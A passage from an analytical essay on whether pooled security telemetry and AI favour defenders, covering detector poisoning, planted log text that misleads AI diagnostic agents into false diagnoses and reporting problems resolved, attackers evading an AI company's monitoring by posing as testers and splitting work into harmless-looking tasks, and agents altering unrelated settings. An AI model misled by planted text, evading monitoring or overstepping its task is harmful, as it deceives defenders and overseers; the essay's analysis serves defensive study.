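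Shah and Tenet both recommend human approval, Shah for commands that change a system and Tenet for every command. That should stop many attacks, but people can be misled too. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details about the system, such as an exact software version, that the attacker had not supplied. None of these experiments measured how often a human reviewer would have approved the false diagnosis. Approval probably works best for a few drastic actions a week, because someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them, and each request delays the response.

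Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any one user or internet address can contribute. If no source could supply more than one in 10,000 examples, an attacker would need at least 50 sources to reach the 0.5% in Košťál and Jureček's experiment. Such limits help less than they seem to, because criminals already trade in accounts and internet addresses to get around them, as Bursztein notes.

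Bursztein would also compare each new detector with the previous one on the same traffic, and release it only if it correctly labels a fixed set of trusted examples. Košťál and Jureček's poisoned detector would have passed a test on ordinary files, so the trusted set also has to contain altered malware, preferably of kinds that attackers have not used yet. The comparison on live traffic could also miss the poisoning if the attacker waited until the new detector was released before using the altered files.

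### Does a larger pool dilute the poison?

Suppose an attacker can get 1,000 mislabelled files into a detector's training data. If a company trains on 100,000 files of its own, the mislabelled ones make up about 1%. If 100 such companies pool their files, the same 1,000 make up about 0.01%, a tenth of the smallest share that Košťál and Jureček tested. Pooling therefore dilutes the mislabelled files, at least when the attacker can supply only a fixed number of them.

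But a detector trained on the pool protects all 100 companies. An attacker who supplied 100,000 bad files would again control 1% of the data and would weaken every company's defences at once. If the required share stays the same as the pool grows, the number of bad files needed per victim does not change. Pooling makes poisoning much harder for a spy who wants one particular company, but it gives little protection against a criminal who will take any victim. A large pool also has more places to insert bad data, and an attacker may be able to gain access by becoming a customer.

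The 2012 false alarms also suggest that pooling data is risky when companies share their conclusions as well as their observations. If one vendor copies another's label, a third may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A pool is safer if its members contribute what they observed and someone checks the labels separately. A large vendor is well placed to check them because it can compare reports about the same file from many customers and pay analysts to settle disagreements.

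A company that relies only on its own records avoids other people's mistakes, but its collection is smaller and easier to influence. If an intruder was already in its systems last month, the intruder's actions are part of its record of normal activity. An intruder with enough time can therefore shape the records, even though an outsider cannot easily test an attack against them in advance.

A large volume of untainted telemetry offers much less protection against planted text aimed at an AI agent. Pasquini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on an online shop and a social network. For every 100 requests, the attacker planted about five or six log entries in the shop and about 75 in the social network. The shop also produced far more telemetry that the attacker could not influence. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time in the shop, compared with 97% in the social network, because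 the agent needed to read only one planted entry.

If a vendor runs the same agent for all its customers, text that works against one customer will probably work against many others. The vendor could protect all of them once it discovered the first case, but it is less likely to discover that case if the agent has wrongly reported the problem as resolved.

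## Can attackers work where defenders cannot see?

An attacker doesn't need to corrupt telemetry if they do most of their work on machines the defender doesn't monitor. Suppose an intruder wants to enter a company through its firewall. They buy the same type of firewall, use AI to search its software for a flaw, and practise on it for several weeks. The company has no record of any of this. The break-in itself might leave only a few network records, because most firewalls cannot run EDR software. If the intruder then logs in with an employee's stolen password, the next record looks like an ordinary login.

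| What the attacker does | What the victim can record | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Searches software for flaws | Nothing | An AI company, if the attacker uses its model |
| Practises on their own copy of a product | Nothing | The product's vendor, if the copy sends it records |
| Breaks into a router, firewall or industrial device | The device's own logs and network flow records | Sometimes the manufacturer |
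| Logs in with a stolen password | A login that looks ordinary | A vendor that has seen the same address attack someone else |
| Moves on to laptops and servers | EDR records, where the software is installed | The EDR vendor |

Manufacturers of firewalls and routers generally don't let customers install other companies' software on them, and many industrial controllers are too old or too limited to run it. Customers therefore depend on the device's own logs, which an intruder in full control of the device may be able to change. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record, reports Google's count of 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026. Twenty of them, about 14%, were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. The share of intrusions that start in these devices could be quite different, because a single flaw in a popular firewall can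 let attackers into thousands of networks.

This blind spot rarely hides a whole intrusion. An attacker who wants customer files usually has to move from the firewall to a server, where EDR may record the activity. But a spy who only wants to read the traffic passing through a router can stay on the router, where EDR doesn't run.

Telemetry pooled from a vendor's customers can help expose a login with a stolen password if the intruder connects from an address used to attack another customer last week. The company could not have known about that earlier attack on its own. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, stops many of these logins without any telemetry.

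### AI and the search for flaws

AI has greatly widened the first of these gaps, the search for flaws. Most publicly reported flaws receive an identifier in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Greig reports that in September experts were still projecting 96,000 for the full year.

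Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in reported flaws to people searching code with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, more flaws also get identifiers because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue them. Attackers don't report the flaws they intend to use. The CVE count is therefore fairly good evidence that searching has become easier, but weaker evidence of how many unknown flaws attackers hold.

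Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, and KIberblick reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. VulnCheck knew of exploitation for a similar share of the flaws that researchers had found with AI tools (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

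But 1.4% of a much larger total can still mean more attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, showing that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of known exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, already more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. At that pace, the yearly total would rise by about two-thirds.

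The evidence on speed is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But despite a surge in new flaws, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited only about 200 within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

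All of these figures count only exploitation that somebody noticed, so they leave out attacks that telemetry misses. In November 2026, VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, online in seven countries as decoys to attract attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, which exploited eight flaws, none of them on CISA's list. The true share of exploited flaws is therefore higher than 1.4%, perhaps much higher for flaws in software that few defenders watch.

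### The repair backlog

A flaw that defenders find first helps them only if someone repairs it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes its progress. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
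|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of repairs is in dispute. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported another 4,866 that were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. Anthropic may update ledger entries more slowly than its overall total of repairs. Depending on the count, maintainers have repaired between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

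Both figures make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, and Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Even so, the number of entries marked as fixed rose by only 15 in those two months.

Some reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Outside firms confirmed a far higher share of findings, 94.2%, but maintainers can ask Anthropic to send findings without outside review. Either way, someone who knows the code has to spend time on each report, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

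Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaws. The rate at which outsiders rediscover flaws would show how dangerous the backlog is, but the 1,670 duplicates in the ledger don't measure it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck instead treats the duplicates as a sign that other people find a flaw first when a report waits too long.

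The backlog may not last, as Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would favour defenders, since attackers can't exploit a flaw against anyone who has installed the patch for it. However, developers keep writing new code, and AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes.

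### What owners know about their own systems

Companies repair their own software much faster than volunteers repair open-source software. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose because the 2,100 flaws were probably less serious on average. Still, Anthropic's explanation is convincing: a company can fix a flaw in its own code directly, whereas an outsider has to report it and wait for a volunteer to fix it.

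The public ledger leaves out most of what Glasswing has found. The Hacker News reports that a survey of some of the partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from open-source scanning through October. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that flaws which partners find and patch in their own software never appear in the ledger. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many of the 129,000 the partners have repaired.

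Private source code gives its owner a further advantage. An attacker looking for flaws in a commercial product usually has only the compiled program, which is harder to analyse than source code. AI will probably narrow this difference, but the owner can use the same AI on the source code and design documents, and can consult the engineers who wrote them.

The advantage weakens as soon as the owner publishes a fix, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Google thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for unknown flaws. Greig describes a case in which an AI research agent working for defenders discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven. Customers who were slow to install the fix were arguably worse off for a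 while, even though the defenders had found the flaw first.

Companies also have far more patches to install than before. By Talos's count, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the October flaws when the patches came out, so a company gains a lot by installing the right patches first.

Telemetry can help with this choice. Suppose a company's software contains 2,000 of this year's published flaws. If attackers exploit 1.4% of them, only 28 matter, but the company doesn't know which. A severity score describes only how bad a flaw could be in general. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams also need to know which flaws attackers are using, which of their machines are exposed and what an attack would cost the business. The company can use its own records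 to find out which machines are exposed.

Information about which flaws attackers are using comes from vendors, but much of it is public. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives away its list of exploited flaws. Its OpenEMR decoys caught the first attacks within a day of the flaws' publication, without using any customers' records. All of those attacks came from just 12 internet addresses. Decoys work best against attackers who try every machine they can find, and a spy who targets one hospital would probably never touch them.

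A company doesn't need a vendor's pooled telemetry to have its own source code or an inventory of its exposed machines. Both support Venables's argument that defenders know their own environment better than attackers do, at least for companies that write their own software and keep good records. A small business that runs other people's software doesn't have the source code, and often doesn't have an inventory either.

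### Records from attackers' machines

Security companies sometimes see attackers' preparations that their customers can't. In October 2024, the British security company Sophos published *Pacific Rim*, an account of more than five years of attacks on its firewalls by groups based in China. Sophos identified some firewalls that the attackers apparently used for research and testing, and it installed extra monitoring software on them. The software let Sophos observe some attacks while they were still in development.

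The case is encouraging because it involved firewalls, which customers can hardly monitor. But besides collecting a large pool of data, Sophos had to work out which of its devices belonged to attackers and then deliberately spy on them. Few manufacturers have the staff for this, and some would hesitate over the legal risk.

In 2025, an attacker installed a trial of endpoint software from the American security company Huntress on their own computer. Huntress recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents. The computer's records, including its browser history, showed how the attacker researched targets and used AI tools in daily work. Some people in the industry were more worried about how much Huntress could see on a customer's machine than impressed by the catch.

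Both companies benefited from attackers' carelessness. An attacker who has read their accounts can test products on an offline machine, which sends no records to any vendor. But success against an offline copy proves less if the product normally does part of its analysis on the vendor's servers. Vendors can make offline tests even less informative by moving more detection to those servers. This advantage would outlast any individual attacker's mistakes, and it depends on control of the servers at least as much as on the data they hold.

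### What AI companies see

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, during which it banned accounts and warned the affected organisations. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

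Anthropic could tell that the same operation was attacking 30 organisations, which no single victim could have seen, but it found out too late for some of them. The attackers had disguised their purpose by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests and by breaking the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's records were useful mainly because investigators could use them to put the tasks back together.

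In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's developer. The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool and let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in case a password is stolen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use the exploit against many victims. Google told the tool's developer, who released a fix. Mistakes by the criminals had probably also hindered the exploit.

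The exploit's code showed signs of AI use. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) lists tutorial-style explanatory comments, unusually tidy formatting and a severity score that the AI had apparently invented. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and could not say which model they had used, so they were not detected through an AI company's usage records.

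Google's report also drew on data from Gemini, its threat intelligence group and its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*. The case therefore supports the claim that a company with many sources of data on attackers can catch things others miss. It is weaker evidence that private telemetry helps defenders recognise AI-written attacks, because the clues were visible to anyone who had the code, and a criminal could remove them in a few minutes.

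### How long can this view last?

Much of the public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on AI companies' security analyses for its conclusion that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. These analyses can only cover attackers who use a monitored model.

Attackers can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. If the lag is six months, an attack that first becomes possible with a commercial model in January is possible on private hardware by July. Until then, the company that runs the commercial model may be the only outsider that can watch attackers learn the attack, and it can warn others to expect it.

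If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, AI companies would get this opportunity again with each generation of models, but only with attackers who need the latest one. A criminal who wants to write convincing emails or find simple flaws in neglected software may already have a good enough model on their own computer. As open-weight models improve, they will be good enough for more kinds of attack, and AI companies will see a smaller share of attacks even if the lag never changes.

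The lag could also matter less to spies than to criminals. A state that values secrecy might accept a weaker model to keep its targets out of an American company's records. Yet the group in Anthropic's 2025 case, which Anthropic considered state-sponsored, chose a monitored model. It may have needed the better model or expected its cover story to work. Now that AI companies have published several such cases, similar groups have more reason to avoid monitored models.

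Lohn describes three possible futures, in which a few organisations control access to powerful AI, they have only limited control, or the models have spread to everyone. AI companies' records are most valuable in the first. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. Even if none of them published its model's parameters, attackers could split their work among several providers so that each saw only part of it.

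Stolen accounts are a problem even when an AI company keeps complete records. Anthropic gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first request. With the access meant for authorised attack testing, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. An attacker who took over an account with this access would have the same abilities, and the requests would resemble the owner's normal work.

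The AI company then faces the same difficulty as an employer when an employee's password is stolen. It might notice that the account is active at odd hours or has turned to unfamiliar targets. A record of which systems each tester has permission to attack would help more, but the company would have to collect it from customers and keep it up to date.

Privacy limits the records further. Companies put confidential documents and source code into AI models, and many want the provider to delete them quickly or never store them. A provider can still check each request automatically as it arrives. This works against someone who openly asks for help with a crime, but much less well against an attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking requests, because the provider needs the earlier requests to recognise the plan. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days may miss an operation that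 lasts three months.

If AI companies reported fewer cases, the drop would therefore be hard to interpret. Attackers might have given up on AI, which seems unlikely, or moved to models that nobody else can monitor.

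## Does seeing more lead to stopping more?

Suppose the company in the stolen-password example has the right record, a VPN login from an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. To stop the theft, it has to collect that record where the intruder can't delete it, notice it among the day's other logins, decide that it belongs to an intruder, and cut off the account before the intruder copies the files. More telemetry directly helps only with collecting, and better detectors help with noticing, but the night-shift analyst may still lack the authority to lock a director's account.

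Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes failures at every step. It draws on more than 750 incidents that the company's Unit 42 team investigated in 2025. Some victims had endpoint protection in one business unit but not in another. Others kept crucial records in separate systems that nobody compared. Investigators needed evidence from at least two sources in 87% of cases, and from as many as ten in complex ones. Even when a SOC had noticed an attack, unclear ownership and manual checks often delayed the response. Palo Alto has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells products that combine records and automate responses. Companies also call Unit 42 only when an attack is out of control, so its cases probably make defenders look worse than they are.

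### The theft of government email in 2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts.

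The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's email service accepts a token signed with such a key as proof that a user has logged in, so the group could make its own tokens without stealing any passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it for company and government accounts too.

The State Department's SOC noticed odd activity on 15 June. The next day, a detection rule its analysts had written, "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

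The licence alone would not have been enough. State's analysts also drew on three years of dealing with unusual mailbox access. They had listed every application that normally opened the department's mail, and their rule looked for departures from that pattern. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this enormous log in any detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

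The alerts could also have had an innocent cause, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State rated them as moderate but called Microsoft the same day and kept investigating over a holiday weekend. By 19 June it had confirmed that the group had opened six mailboxes. The analysts had quickly noticed that the people affected were working on the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing, which made espionage a likely explanation. A vendor looking at the same log entries might not have known about the trip.

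Microsoft had far more telemetry than the State Department, but it did not discover the intrusion until the department reported it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft could probably have detected the intrusion itself if it had checked for tokens that its own systems had not produced. Once Microsoft knew about the key, it could use its records to search for the other victims, because its systems no longer used that key and any token signed with it had to be a forgery. Nobody else could have identified most of those victims. This supports the vendors' argument about pooled data, although Microsoft needed a customer's analysts to find the intrusion first.

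Diagnosing the intrusion took longer than detecting it. Microsoft first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, eight days after State's call. It had warned the Commerce Department only the day before. Microsoft initially gave Commerce 21 June as the date of the data theft, but logs later showed that the group had first got in on 6 June.

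Commerce then asked for the logs to assess the damage itself. Microsoft switched on the detailed log, but this recorded only new activity, because Microsoft had never collected earlier entries for customers without the licence. Microsoft also shared parts of some other records, but they were too incomplete for a full assessment. The British victims had the same problem.

Some individual victims ignored Microsoft's warnings because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password. He did so without using the suspicious-looking link, but a new password doesn't stop a group that can forge tokens. He learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

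CISA later re-created the theft as far as it could without the key and concluded that the group could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. An attacker can rewrite a malicious file until a scanner fails to detect it, but here the group's only option was to make the entries look normal. Such a record is more useful to defenders than many records that an attacker can avoid creating.

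After criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to provide the enhanced logging for free, according to CIO Dive. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted every cloud provider to give customers a log of all access to their business data at no extra cost, and to keep it for at least six months. Customers benefit from these logs only if an analyst or an AI agent reads them.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

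Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Google's Mandiant publishes the median for the cases it investigates. The latest figure in the table comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and the older ones were reported in RSA Conference's *Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, Medianet (2024), an earlier SecurityWeek article and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

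| Year | Median days before discovery |
|---|---|
| 2011 (first report) | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came before 2020, and so before the current generation of AI. Since 2023 the median has gone up slightly.

The low point and the recent rise in dwell time both partly reflect changes in the mix of attackers. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and their share of Mandiant's cases rose from 18% in 2022 to 23% in 2023. Medianet reports that this probably explains the shorter dwell time. In 2025, Mandiant saw more spies and more North Korean workers who got jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median dwell time for each of these groups was 122 days.

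In 2025, 52% of the victims in Mandiant's cases first found evidence of the intrusion themselves. An outsider told 34% of them, and the attackers told the remaining 14%. A year earlier, victims and outsiders had each been first in 43% of cases. The change suggests organisations are getting better at watching their own systems, although the victims' share would also rise if outsiders sent fewer warnings. In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves first in 44%, slightly more than the 41% in which victims noticed first.

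The longest intrusions tend to involve equipment that EDR doesn't cover. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, malware that spies install on network devices, lasted 393 days on average, so logs kept for the usual 90 days would no longer cover the initial break-in. The victim often can't determine what the intruder took, and may have to tell its customers to assume their data was stolen.

Other companies publish lower medians. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares Mandiant's 11 days with seven from Unit 42 and two from the security company Sophos. The Sophos figure includes customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems continuously. In cases without ransomware, the median was one day for these customers and 11.5 days for organisations that called Sophos in after an attack. In ransomware cases, it was three days for the monitored customers and four days for the others.

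This comparison suggests that having someone watch the telemetry matters most when the intruder is quiet. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because most organisations that make an emergency call have defences that already missed something.

### Seconds, minutes and days

deSouza contrasts these delays with a much shorter time. He writes that AI agents are accelerating attacks, and that the handoff between an attack's first and second stages now takes 22 seconds instead of eight hours. The number comes from Mandiant, which explains it differently. Groups that specialise in breaking in used to sell their access on criminal markets. Many now work directly with a partner, such as a ransomware gang, and install the partner's tools during the original break-in. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes as the head of Mandiant's consulting business that it does not regard 2025 as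 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

After a 22-second handoff, the second group still needs time to find and copy the files. But a SOC can no longer leave a minor malware alert until the morning on the assumption that nobody dangerous has the access yet.

The time from entry to data theft better indicates how quickly defenders have to act. Palo Alto Networks reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less in 2025, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier, and calls this a fourfold increase in speed. But the share that took less than an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. The share that took 72 minutes or less was 25% in 2025 and must have been at least 19% in 2024, so it rose by at most six percentage points. The fastest attacks became somewhat more common, a less dramatic change than a fourfold increase.

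The median time to theft was two days, while Mandiant's median time to discovery was 14 days. The two companies investigate different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many thieves finish well before anyone notices them. Faster detection can therefore bring little benefit until it takes less time than the theft. A company that cut its detection time from 14 days to seven would still be too late to stop a thief who needed two. Cutting it from three days to one would help much more, even though that saves fewer days. If the intruder is instead a spy who reads new email every week, each day saved helps.

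As evidence of defenders' speed, deSouza cites the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and deSouza doesn't say which threats the bank counted or how it timed them. The figures are also inconsistent, since going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a reduction of about 97%, while a 99.9% reduction would leave less than three seconds. Elsewhere deSouza calls the 90 seconds a time to resolution, which would be a bigger achievement than detection alone. Morgan Stanley may well have improved a lot, but as a large bank it was already much better protected than most companies.

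### Organisations that adopt defences late

Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that the debate about whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks organisations that barely invest in defence. These "trailing-edge" organisations run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

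Many such organisations have avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. Suppose a gang thinks it has a 5% chance of getting $20,000 from a small company, an expected return of $1,000. If the attack costs $3,000 in skilled labour, the gang will choose another target. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the company becomes worth attacking, even though its defences are no worse.

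Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on human habits such as working hours and reused code. More people might then risk an attack.

The paper draws on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that additional investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. The first few flaws an attacker finds are probably ones the defender has missed. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps looking can eventually find them all. The same AI could therefore help Google defend itself but leave a small manufacturer worse off.

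Size does not guarantee good defences. In March 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security warned the credit-reporting company Equifax about a serious flaw in software it used. Equifax's staff started patching immediately and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice the unusual traffic for 76 days. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

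Before the breach, an internal audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations. It had enough warnings but too few staff and unclear responsibilities, so another source of data probably would not have prevented the breach.

Even if AI makes round-the-clock monitoring cheap enough for a small company, someone there still has to buy it, connect it and let it act. Murphy and Stone expect many late adopters to invest only after suffering serious damage. These organisations probably benefit most from protection that requires no decision from them, such as a log or an automatic update that the supplier switches on for everyone.

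### Prevention or faster reaction?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, thinks the industry puts too much emphasis on reacting quickly. In his blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he rejects the claims that AI has given attackers a new "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. A language model is very slow compared with earlier worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The Morris worm reached about a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and infected nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

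Hutchins, who has studied criminals' own systems for more than a decade, says most criminals still don't use generative AI, because they can buy a ready-made criminal service that works better than anything they would build with it. He also thinks news coverage distorts people's impressions, since almost any attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing does not. One widely reported example of AI ransomware turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

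His main conclusion is that the measures that stop even the fastest attacks are old and need no AI. For example, Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry outbreak, and companies that had installed it didn't have to react faster than the worm spread, because their computers were immune.

One weakness in the comparison with worms is that WannaCry tried the same flaw on every computer, whereas an AI agent that fails with one method can try another. Hutchins is probably right about what most criminals were doing in September 2026, but the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion had come two months earlier. His experience of how criminals worked in the past is weaker evidence of what they will do with much better models.

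The argument for automating the response is that prevention sometimes fails. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before a patch comes out. Palo Alto Networks therefore advises companies to decide in advance what software may do without asking, such as cancelling a login or isolating a machine. In August 2026, the company's researchers told reporters that AI had caused a generational shift in the balance between protecting information and compromising it (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*).

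Palo Alto's own data also supports Hutchins. In more than 90% of the incidents it investigated, preventable gaps such as misconfigured systems or missing protection contributed to the intrusion. This suggests that many companies would gain more from fixing known problems than from responding a few minutes faster. But investigators can nearly always find such a gap afterwards, so the figure doesn't mean that companies could cheaply have prevented nine attacks in ten.

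The Microsoft case supports both sides. Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Later that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand because doing so had contributed to a major outage, but it had not yet automated the process. Automated replacement would have made the stolen key useless by 2023. Other cloud providers limited what a single key could open or kept a list of every token they issued. None of these measures requires data about attackers. But the State Department could not replace Microsoft's keys, and its log was its only protection against Microsoft's mistake.

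Automated responses can disrupt a company's own operations. A SOC that receives 1,000 false alerts a day can't let software isolate a machine for each one, and an attacker might set off alerts on purpose to make the company shut down its own servers. Automation is safest when false alarms are rare or the response is mild, such as asking a user to log in again.

A company's private records could also help here. If the records show that a server runs the payroll and that today is payday, the software can block the suspicious account and leave the server running. This use of telemetry gets less attention than detection, but attackers can't easily practise against it.

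### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI agents are better at attack or defence by pitting two teams of them against each other. Each team received an identical machine with deliberate flaws, and one agent repaired it while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, which gave 46 results for each role.

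| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent breaks in | 13 (28.3%) |
| The defending agent repairs at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| It repairs a flaw and all services stay available | 11 (23.9%) |
| It also keeps the attacker out throughout | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders had a statistically significant lead when repairing one flaw was enough. The lead disappeared when they also had to keep the machine's services running. Under both stricter definitions of a successful defense, the attackers' success rate was higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With so few matches, the strictest comparison is compatible with anything from a defender lead of about four percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30.

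An even simpler definition of success, that no attacker got in, would put the defenders far ahead. The attackers broke into 13 machines, so the other 33 would count as successes, including many that the defending agent had failed to repair properly. By the strictest measure in the table, there were only seven. Both numbers are accurate, so a vendor could report whichever suited its argument.

The defending agents often lost points by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote access. A company that lets an agent respond to attacks on its own runs the same risk. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also be better at breaking in.

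The contest provides little evidence about telemetry because the researchers did not vary how much data either side could see. Defenders also had full control of their machines from the start, while attackers had only an address. Fifteen minutes was too short for most attacks to get past the first stage, and people sometimes had to redirect agents that got stuck. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents. Repeating the contest with and without a month of the machine's past logs would be an easy way to test whether such logs help a defending agent.

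### Why more detections can be bad news

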